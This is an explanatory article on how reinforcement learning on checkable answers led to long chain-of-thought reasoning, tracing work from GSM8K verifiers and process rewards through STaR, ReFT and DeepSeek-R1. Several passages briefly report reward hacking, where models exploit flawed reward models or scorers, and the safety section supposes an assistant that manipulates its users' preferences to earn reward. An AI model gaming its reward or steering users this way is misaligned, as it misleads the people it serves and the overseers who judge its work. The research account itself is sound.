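# How reinforcement learning on correct answers produced long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models, and who expected it

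## What was found, and the ideas needed to follow it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before answering. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. These models performed much better than earlier language models on mathematics, programming and science questions.

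Researchers start with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, let it write freely before answering, and adjust it so that the writing that led to correct answers becomes more likely. After enough rounds, the model writes thousands of words on a hard problem, checks its own steps, drops approaches that fail, and gets far more problems right. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest version of the experiment, in which accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For that run, nobody at DeepSeek wrote worked examples of how to check a solution.

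This bundles together four claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

1. The model learns to reason by reinforcement learning, meaning trial, error and reward, and not by imitating solutions that people wrote.
2. A reward for the final answer is enough. Nobody has to grade the steps.
3. The model works in one long chain of text, with no separate program searching through alternatives.
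4. Accuracy rises with the computation spent on training, and also with the computation spent thinking about each question.

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), makes the claims about reinforcement learning and about computation. The claims about the reward and the single chain come mostly from DeepSeek, which published its method.

### How a language model writes, and how it learns

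A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in some text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the slightly longer text, and carries on until it draws a token that marks the end. That is the account Lambert gives in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, and nothing about reasoning models changes it. The probability of a whole answer is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

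$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The model is written as $\pi$, for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. In this case the actions are tokens.

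Because of the random draw, the same question gets different answers on different tries, some right and some wrong. Training needs this variety, because a reward can't favor right answers over wrong ones if every answer is the same. The model also cannot delete a token it has written. If it makes a mistake in line three, it can only write later that line three was wrong.

Training usually begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token in an enormous collection of text as probable as possible. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that pretraining counts every token equally, whatever its quality. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not especially likely to do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the calculation on a much smaller set of prompts paired with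 good responses. For mathematics, that means collecting worked solutions and training the model to reproduce them.

Both stages teach the model by imitation, which may be a poor way to learn to reason because a published solution leaves out the author's failed attempts and checks for mistakes, such as a wrong sign. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning in its simplest experiment because it suspected that human solutions would limit the approaches the model tried.

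Still, the claim that the model does not learn by imitation can only apply to the last stage of training. DeepSeek says that before reinforcement learning, its base model had already been trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Even an ordinary language model will write one if the prompt asks it to think step by step, and it then does better on problems that need several steps. This is partly because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and can read what it has already written, so a longer chain gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. A long chain of thought, such as o1 and R1 produce, is a single chain of thousands of tokens in which the model checks its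 work, backtracks and tries other approaches.

### What earns a reward

A verifiable answer is one that a program can check. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course gives two examples. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if the number extracted from its answer is 77. A model asked to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers gets the same reward if the function returns 55 for the tenth number. DeepSeek's mathematics problems worked like the first example, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

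Checking an answer is a much weaker test than checking the reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's science questions had four options, so a model that guessed would earn the full reward a quarter of the time, even if the reasoning it wrote first was nonsense.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward arrives at the end of each step of the reasoning. If $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at token $t$, then in the notation of Wang and colleagues an outcome reward is

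$$r_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

while a process reward can be non-zero at every token that ends a step.

The distinction between outcome and process rewards is separate from the question of what computes the reward. An outcome reward can come from a fixed rule, such as comparing two numbers or running some tests, or from a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers or steps. Process rewards usually need a reward model or a human grader, since few rules can check whether a step in an argument is sound. DeepSeek used fixed rules for its reasoning problems and avoided reward models there, on the grounds that a model under heavy training learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is called reward hacking.

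### One answer, many answers, and search

Since answers vary from one try to the next, "how often is the model right?" has more than one meaning. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model gets a particular question right with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

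Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how many questions they solve when given more tries. Suppose one model always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the rest, while another solves every question half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten tries per question, the first still solves 50% of the questions, while the second solves 99.9%.

Pass@k can make a model look more useful than it is, because someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the $k$. Majority voting selects the most common of many sampled answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. It works well when the wrong answers differ from one another and badly when the model keeps making the same mistake. OpenAI reported o1's exam scores both for a single answer and for a majority vote over 64 answers.

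Voting is one way to use test-time compute, the computation that goes into answering a question after training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this computation can go into more samples or longer chains. A third possibility is explicit search, in which the model supplies candidate steps and a program outside it branches, scores and selects partial solutions. In Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in programs that play Go, the program keeps a tree of partial solutions, tries continuations from the promising branches, and uses the results to determine where to search next.

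In a long chain of thought, the model may try one approach, give up on it and try another, which looks like search. But this happens within a single stream of tokens, and no outside program keeps a search tree or decides when to turn back. DeepSeek drew this contrast and added that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones.

### The rule that turns rewards into learning

What the training tries to maximise is the average reward:

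$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over questions $x$ from a training set $D$ and over answers $y$ that the model writes.

Neural networks normally learn by following a slope, and at first sight there isn't one. The reward for a given answer is 0 or 1, and nudging a parameter does nothing to it. What the nudge does change is how often the model writes that answer. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and putting this into the average gives the basic policy-gradient rule:

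$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

On the left, $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the log-probability the model gave to token $t$ when writing it, and its gradient is the direction that makes that token more likely in that place. The sum runs over all the tokens of the answer, and the reward $r(x,y)$ multiplies the whole sum. A training step estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of sampled answers, then moves the parameters a small distance, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This raises the log-probability of sampled text in proportion to its reward.

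The rule doesn't depend on how the checker works. It uses the reward only as a multiplier, so the reward can come from a compiler or from a comparison of two strings.

Wang and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning and the rule above as the same sum of log-probability gradients with different weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always 1 and the text comes from a curated set, while in the rule, the weight is the reward and the text comes from the model. With rewards of 0 and 1, the rule amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with new ones sampled as the model changes. That does not sound like a way to discover anything, so people might understandably have expected little from it.

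In practice, researchers subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so the weight becomes $r(x,y) - b$. As long as $b$ does not depend on the answer being weighted, this makes the update less noisy without changing its average. A common choice for $b$ is the average reward over several answers to the same question, which is roughly what DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, uses. If the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Wrong answers now also contribute to the update, which makes the model less likely to write them.

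If all 16 answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. To learn from a question, the starting model must therefore already answer it correctly often enough for a correct answer to appear in the batch. If the model gets a question right once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 will contain a correct answer about 1.6% of the time. *InT* (2026), a paper on learning from failed attempts, treats these all-wrong batches as a large source of information that training on outcome rewards leaves unused.

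### Which tokens helped?

In the rule, the reward multiplies the whole sum, so every token in an answer gets the same weight.

One of the chains that DeepSeek published shows what this means. The problem defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17, and asks for the one $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. The model begins with geometry. Each square root is the length of a sloping segment, so the sum is the length of a path that goes 17 across and $n^2$ up. It remarks that the path might be treated as one straight line, decides that this won't work, and switches to calculus. Many lines later it arrives at $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, wonders whether that is too simple, goes over its steps, factors 289, and gets $n = 12$. That is correct.

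In reinforcement learning, this chain would receive a single reward of 1 for its few thousand tokens. (Chains in DeepSeek's mathematics collection average about 6,100 tokens.) The rule would then make every part of the chain more likely, giving the same weight to the factoring that solved the problem, the recheck and the filler. It would also reinforce the decision to abandon the straight line, which was a mistake because the shortest path between two points is straight and Pythagoras gives its length immediately as $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$.

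Now suppose the model had written the same derivation but got the last subtraction wrong. The reward would be 0 and, with a baseline, the whole derivation would become less likely, including the correct steps. *CAPO* (2025) describes the correct parts of such answers as unfairly penalised and proposes a way to penalise only the faulty steps.

The credit assignment problem is working out which actions in a long sequence deserve credit for a result that arrives only at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, reports that responses to reasoning problems range from about 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with one right-or-wrong signal for each response.

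The crude rule is correct on average. A turn of phrase that makes no difference is no more likely to appear in right answers than in wrong ones, so over enough samples the updates for and against it cancel, while a habit that helps is reinforced more often than it is discouraged. This may take many samples, because each extra token adds noise to the update whether or not it mattered. By Zhang's estimate, the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions, and *InT* warns that over hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm the signal. Zhang thinks equal credit works tolerably for reasoning because only a few decisions in a chain are critical, which is plausible, though easier to say after the fact.

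One way to assign credit more finely is to train a second network, a value model, to predict from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn, and to credit each token with the change in that prediction. DeepSeek considered this inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end, and harder still for long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. The other way is to use a process reward, which scores each step and which Zhang regards as credit assignment under a different name. It replaces one signal with dozens, but someone or something has to judge every step, and in a long chain the right judgement is not always clear. In the example above, a grader would have to decide how to score the opening about the straight line, which was correct and offered the quickest way to the answer, but which the model did not use.

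## 2021 to August 2024: the case for rewarding each step and for explicit search

Between 2021 and 2024, many researchers thought language models would reason well only if each step was judged, which is expensive, or if a program searched over the steps. The models of the time seldom recovered from a mistake. They also sometimes reached a right answer through bad reasoning, which a reward for the answer alone would encourage. Game-playing programs had also become superhuman by searching.

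### Learning to score solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one, but OpenAI's GPT-3 could not, even after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Extrapolating from smaller models, they estimated that a model fine-tuned this way would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

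"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) attributes much of language models' trouble with such problems to the way they produce one token after another. Such models have "no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable.

They addressed this by training a second network, a verifier, to choose among many solutions written by the model. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a test problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters without one.

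The verifier is a reward model trained on outcomes, so an answer key supplies all the labels it needs. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell because a larger set was more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The same weakness appeared in later work.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues had trained their solver only on human-written solutions, but Uesato and colleagues also trained theirs on feedback about its own solutions.

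In the version that used only final answers, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept those with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle. In the main process-based version, the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written, without reinforcement learning. Other versions used one of two reward models to choose what the solver learned from. One was trained on final answers, the other on about 10,000 human judgements of individual steps.

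The researchers counted wrong final answers, and they also asked people to look for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 test samples | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on answers | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
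| Imitation, then reward model trained on steps | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only correct final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human explanations, which ran to hundreds of tokens per problem. It led to more reasoning errors, although the raters disagreed so often that the measured 19.8% error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. One solution to a problem about face masks states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the correct answer, 12.

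The bottom two rows are more surprising, because a reward model trained only on final answers led to reasoning as sound as one trained on judgements of steps did. Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, so it had learned something about steps from answers alone. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer in order to check it.

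This was decent evidence that rewarding correct answers could teach a model to produce them, but weaker evidence for using the answer key directly as the reward. Both methods started from the same prompted model, which had an error rate of 54.3% when only one answer was taken per problem. Training on correct answers cut that to 36.4%, while training on the answers that the answer-based reward model scored highest cut it to 31.5%. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that a learned reward model was worth having.

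### Eight hundred thousand step labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on 100 solutions per problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was correct.

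The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. The three methods ranked in the same order on exams too recent to be in the pretraining data. On those exams, with 100 solutions to each problem, the process reward model got 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

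Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained every small reward model on the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Some of the advantage over answer checking came from solutions that reached the right answer by luck, which an answer key labels as good. But step labels still gave better results when the large model also supplied the outcome labels and marked those solutions as wrong. Lightman and colleagues attributed the remaining advantage to easier credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong.

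None of this tested whether a solver learns better from process rewards. Lightman and colleagues used one fixed model to write the solutions at each scale and did not train it by reinforcement learning, which they called a natural next step. They measured how well a scorer picks a correct solution from many candidates. Rewarding a model in training differs in two ways. First, the correct answers to the training problems are available, whereas the scorer has to guess which test answers are right. Second, a model in training can learn to hack the reward, which a fixed model cannot do.

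The labels also made no allowance for solutions that correct their own mistakes. In the main phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first bad step of a solution. And because a solution's score is the product of its steps' scores, one step that the reward model considers wrong lowers the score of the whole solution, even if the next line fixes the mistake. A long chain of thought full of false starts would have scored very badly.

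Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, made the missing comparison on a small scale and did away with the human labellers. To judge a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. If at least one of the eight attempts reached the right answer, the step counted as good. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search. With this method, a wrong step can pass if the model recovers from it.

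They then trained solvers by reinforcement learning with each kind of reward. One solver was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on mathematics. Its score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with an outcome reward model and to 33.0% with a process reward at every step. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9% to 81.8% and 84.1%, respectively. Process rewards worked better, but by less than two points on MATH, the harder test, and both rewards produced only modest gains.

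This result supports only limited conclusions because the outcome reward came from a trained network, not from the answer key. Training also allowed at most 512 tokens, about a twelfth of the average length of the mathematics chains DeepSeek later published, so long reasoning could not have appeared under either reward. DeepSeek, whose staff had co-written *Math-Shepherd*, tried process rewards again while developing R1 and abandoned them. Step-level grading returned in 2025 and 2026, though *VeriGate* (2026) warned that solvers trained directly on such scores can exploit flaws in the scores.

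### The safety argument

Some researchers favored process supervision mainly for safety. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an AI research organisation, published "Supervise process, not outcomes". Lightman and colleagues cite this essay for the argument that rewarding good reasoning directly is safer than using good results as a proxy for it. A model rewarded for results may find strategies that people cannot understand, or that earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

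Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction over many conversations. It could succeed by being useful, or by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, no action is rewarded for a later shift in their preferences, so training does not favour nudging them.

Rewarding each step requires someone who understands the steps, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledged. An engineer can reward a chip design for low power use and small area without knowing how to design chips, but needs that knowledge to judge each design decision. Uesato and colleagues also warned that the written reasoning might not match the computation inside the network, so approving the text would not guarantee that the network had followed the approved process.

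Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, since it was safer and also scored higher, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. They added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Even within mathematics, the result was about choosing among solutions, not training a model to produce them. If rewarding only the answer turned out to train a stronger solver, the same commercial incentive would discourage developers from using process supervision.

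### The argument from compounding errors

Other researchers doubted that any reward could make a long chain reliable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known proponent of this view. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then, according to LeCun's posts from 2023, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

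$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The same formula applies to steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. Halving a small $e$ only doubles the length at which the model fails half the time. For a chain of 6,100 tokens to have an even chance of being correct, the error rate per token would have to be below about one in 8,800. LeCun concluded that training could reduce the problem but never remove it, and that the solution was to stop generating answers one token at a time.

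The algebra is correct, but it needs assumptions. One is that errors are independent of one another, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A more important one is that errors are never repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes the alternative, in which a model that has gone wrong has some chance $r$ of getting back on track at each step. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is then

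$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $r = 0$, this is LeCun's formula. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the probability settles at 91%, however long the chain. Even with a recovery rate of 1%, it settles at 50%. For any $r$ above zero, the probability no longer falls toward zero as the chain grows, and extra length can help if the model uses it to check its work.

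People made this objection at the time. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model thinking in text can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the writer Gwern with making the point in 2023.

Gwern was right that such models could in principle recover from their mistakes, but it was fair to say that most of them almost never did. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model may go on producing wrong output even when its internal state reflects the mistake, as though its task were to continue a wrong answer. Training on published solutions was unlikely to fix this, because these leave out the mistakes. A theorem in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes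 that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

In the same interview, LeCun also argued that language models have a basic flaw. Because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, the effort they put into a question depends only on the length of their answer, whereas people think longer about harder questions. This implies that a model could put more effort into a hard question by writing more before answering. LeCun instead expected the fix to be a system that searches an abstract space of thoughts for the answer with the best score, and only then turns it into words.

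### The example of Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had shown that search could improve on a neural network alone. One network proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and Monte Carlo tree search used both to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, also trained its network to imitate the moves selected by the search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

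This was easy to carry over to reasoning. A step is a move, a partial solution is a position, and a correct answer is a win. The language model proposes steps, and a process reward model scores positions. A model that writes a single chain is like a player who makes the first move that comes to mind. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) followed the pattern closely, using tree search to train networks to propose and score steps in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

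Yao and colleagues' *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used the same puzzle to demonstrate a search method that needed no training. A program prompted the language model for possible first equations, then prompted it to rate each one's chance of leading to 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the best and repeated the process for the second and third equations. GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved only 4% of these puzzles, a figure that *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) repeats. Tree of Thoughts did far better on this and two other tasks, but it needed many more calls to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and four calls for each, which makes around 280 calls.

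A worked solution to this puzzle is three equations long, so a chain that ends there has tried only one combination. The experiment showed that trying many combinations beats trying one. It did not test whether an outside program has to manage the attempts, so the contrast was weaker evidence against single chains than it seemed.

The analogy with Go also has a weak point. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a search that plays a game to the end gets a true result. A program searching for the solution to a new mathematics problem has no answer key to check against, so it has to rely on a learned scorer or the model's own evaluation, even once it has a complete solution.

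### Search and sampling put to the test in 2024

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2, giving each the same budget of up to 256 solutions per problem. The simplest method generated complete solutions and used a process reward model to select one. Beam search scored partial solutions after every step, dropped the low-scoring ones and branched from the rest. Lookahead search also ran each candidate step forward by up to three more steps before scoring it, much as Monte Carlo tree search would.

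Beam search did best with small compute budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than plain sampling. Lookahead search, the most powerful of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of compute. Snell and colleagues blamed the reward model, because a stronger search is better at finding solutions that the model overrates. Here those included solutions padded with repetitive steps and solutions only one or two steps long. They had already stopped using OpenAI's 800,000 labels, because a reward model trained on them was easy to exploit with PaLM's solutions, and had switched to the *Math-Shepherd* method.

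Search helped on problems of medium difficulty, but no method helped much on the hardest ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could match plain sampling with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that the small model could sometimes solve, extra computation while answering could also let it outperform a model about 14 times larger.

Another of their experiments came closer to a long chain of thought. They fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, to teach it to revise. Accuracy rose with each revision, even past the four it had trained on. Revising in sequence narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. But the model also changed about 38% of its correct answers back to wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a scorer to choose among its revisions. The training was necessary because asking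 existing models to fix their own answers mostly failed, even with the strongest commercial ones. Snell and colleagues expected future models to be better at correcting themselves.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, left out the search and sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. This worked very well where a program could check the result. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system fixed 43%.

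On MATH, where only the answer key could check a solution, drawing more samples produced more correct answers but barely improved selection among them. The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best available selection method, among voting and reward models, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

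Some of those rare correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that had led to correct answers on the easier GSM8K and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They did not check chains from MATH, where lucky guesses are more likely over 10,000 tries. Even so, a small model could evidently write correct solutions to many more problems than it usually solved.

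Brown and colleagues concluded that the field needed better verifiers. Their results also support a different response. On training problems, an answer key is enough to pick out the correct solutions, however rare they are. Researchers can then train the model to write more solutions like these, so that it needs fewer tries on new problems.

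## 2022 to August 2024: training on correct answers brings modest gains

Since 2022, researchers had been training language models on correct answers that the models themselves had generated. Scores nearly always rose, typically by five to ten percentage points, before levelling off, and nobody reported a model that had begun to reason at length.

### STaR: keep what works and repeat

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and sets of questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. Their "Self-Taught Reasoner" is a loop:

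1. Show the model a few worked examples, then ask it every training question. It writes one chain of thought and one final answer to each.
2. Compare the final answers with the answer key, and throw away every chain that led to a wrong one.
3. Ask the failed questions again, this time giving the correct answer as a hint. If the model now writes a chain that reaches that answer, keep the chain and delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
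4. Fine-tune the original model on the chains kept in this round.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without the hints, a question that the model always fails would contribute nothing to the training, so progress would end once the model stopped solving new questions.

The loop worked well on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples alone, 68.8% after training without hints, and 72.5% after training with them. The last score nearly matched that of a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. This took 46 rounds, and the number of fine-tuning updates per round grew from 40 to a cap of 7,912.

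Its solutions did not get longer than human ones. On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time, and usually fewer otherwise. In one case it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in a single step.

The method also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling tokens more randomly, but more of the correct answers then came from bad reasoning, and training on those chains made the model worse.

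*EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the loop as its main baseline, but warns that the loop often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

### What the loop leaves out

Zelikman and colleagues presented their loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning. When the reward is 0 or 1, the basic policy-gradient rule multiplies the gradient of every wrong answer by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the answer.

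Full reinforcement learning usually differs from STaR in two ways. It samples new answers after every update or two, so the model learns from its current behaviour. In STaR, one version of the model answers all the questions, and the next version trains on those answers many times. Full reinforcement learning also subtracts a baseline from the reward, so wrong answers contribute to the training.

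The baseline matters for correct answers too when researchers sample many answers to each question. Suppose a model tries two questions 16 times each, and gets the easy one right 15 times and the hard one right once. Filtering keeps 15 solutions to the easy question and one to the hard question, so the model trains mostly on a question it can already answer. If the baseline is the average reward, each correct answer to the easy question has a weight of 1/16 and the single correct answer to the hard question has a weight of 15/16, so the total weight on correct answers is the same for both questions.

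### The same loop with larger models

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried the loop on PaLM 2, a family of commercial models much stronger than GPT-J. Their version, ReST-EM, dropped the hints, which in early tests had produced many more chains with a right answer and wrong reasoning. They sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To stop easy problems from dominating, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. They also ran the loop on APPS, a set of programming problems, checking solutions with test cases.

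On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 points for the smaller model and 6.34 for the larger, which reached 41.9% in the third and last round. Most of the gain came in the first round. After that, accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, but test accuracy barely moved, and test accuracy on the programming problems fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting, or learning the particular training problems rather than how to solve problems in general.

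Their most encouraging result was that the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones. They took about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once and trained it on either one human solution or one of its own solutions to each. The result was some evidence against the idea that human explanations set the standard for a model to imitate.

They had considered full reinforcement learning but avoided it because constantly drawing new samples from a very large model takes a lot of compute. The largest model in these trials therefore received only a small amount of the simplest form of training.

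### Learning from wrong answers

In *ReFT* (2024), Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance used full reinforcement learning on two smaller open models, CodeLlama-7B and Galactica-6.7B. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on worked solutions, then switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models at the time. PPO builds on the policy-gradient rule. It trains a value model to supply the baseline and discourages any one update from changing a token's probability too much.

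For questions with numerical answers, the reward at the end of a solution was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is a number, but the wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{if the program finds no answer} \end{cases}$$

They subtracted a penalty from this reward for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. When they removed the penalty, training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero. Removing the small reward for a wrong number lowered accuracy by less than one point. They used no reward model, so their reward was very close to the one DeepSeek used for R1 a year later.

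On GSM8K, CodeLlama scored 43.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 53.3% after reinforcement learning. When it wrote its solutions as Python programs, the scores were 63.7% and 75.3%. During reinforcement learning, the model went through about 7,400 questions 300 times, generating about 2.2 million solutions of up to 700 tokens each.

Luong and colleagues also trained models only on the models' own correct answers. In one version they collected all the samples in advance, and in the other they drew new ones at each step, as PPO does. With CodeLlama, these versions scored 45.1% and 44.7% for solutions in words, far below PPO's 53.3%. They concluded that wrong answers are essential to the training. But the version with new samples also lacked the penalty for drifting, so wrong answers may not explain the whole gap. With Galactica, PPO was hardly better for solutions in words, at 48.1% against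 47.8%.

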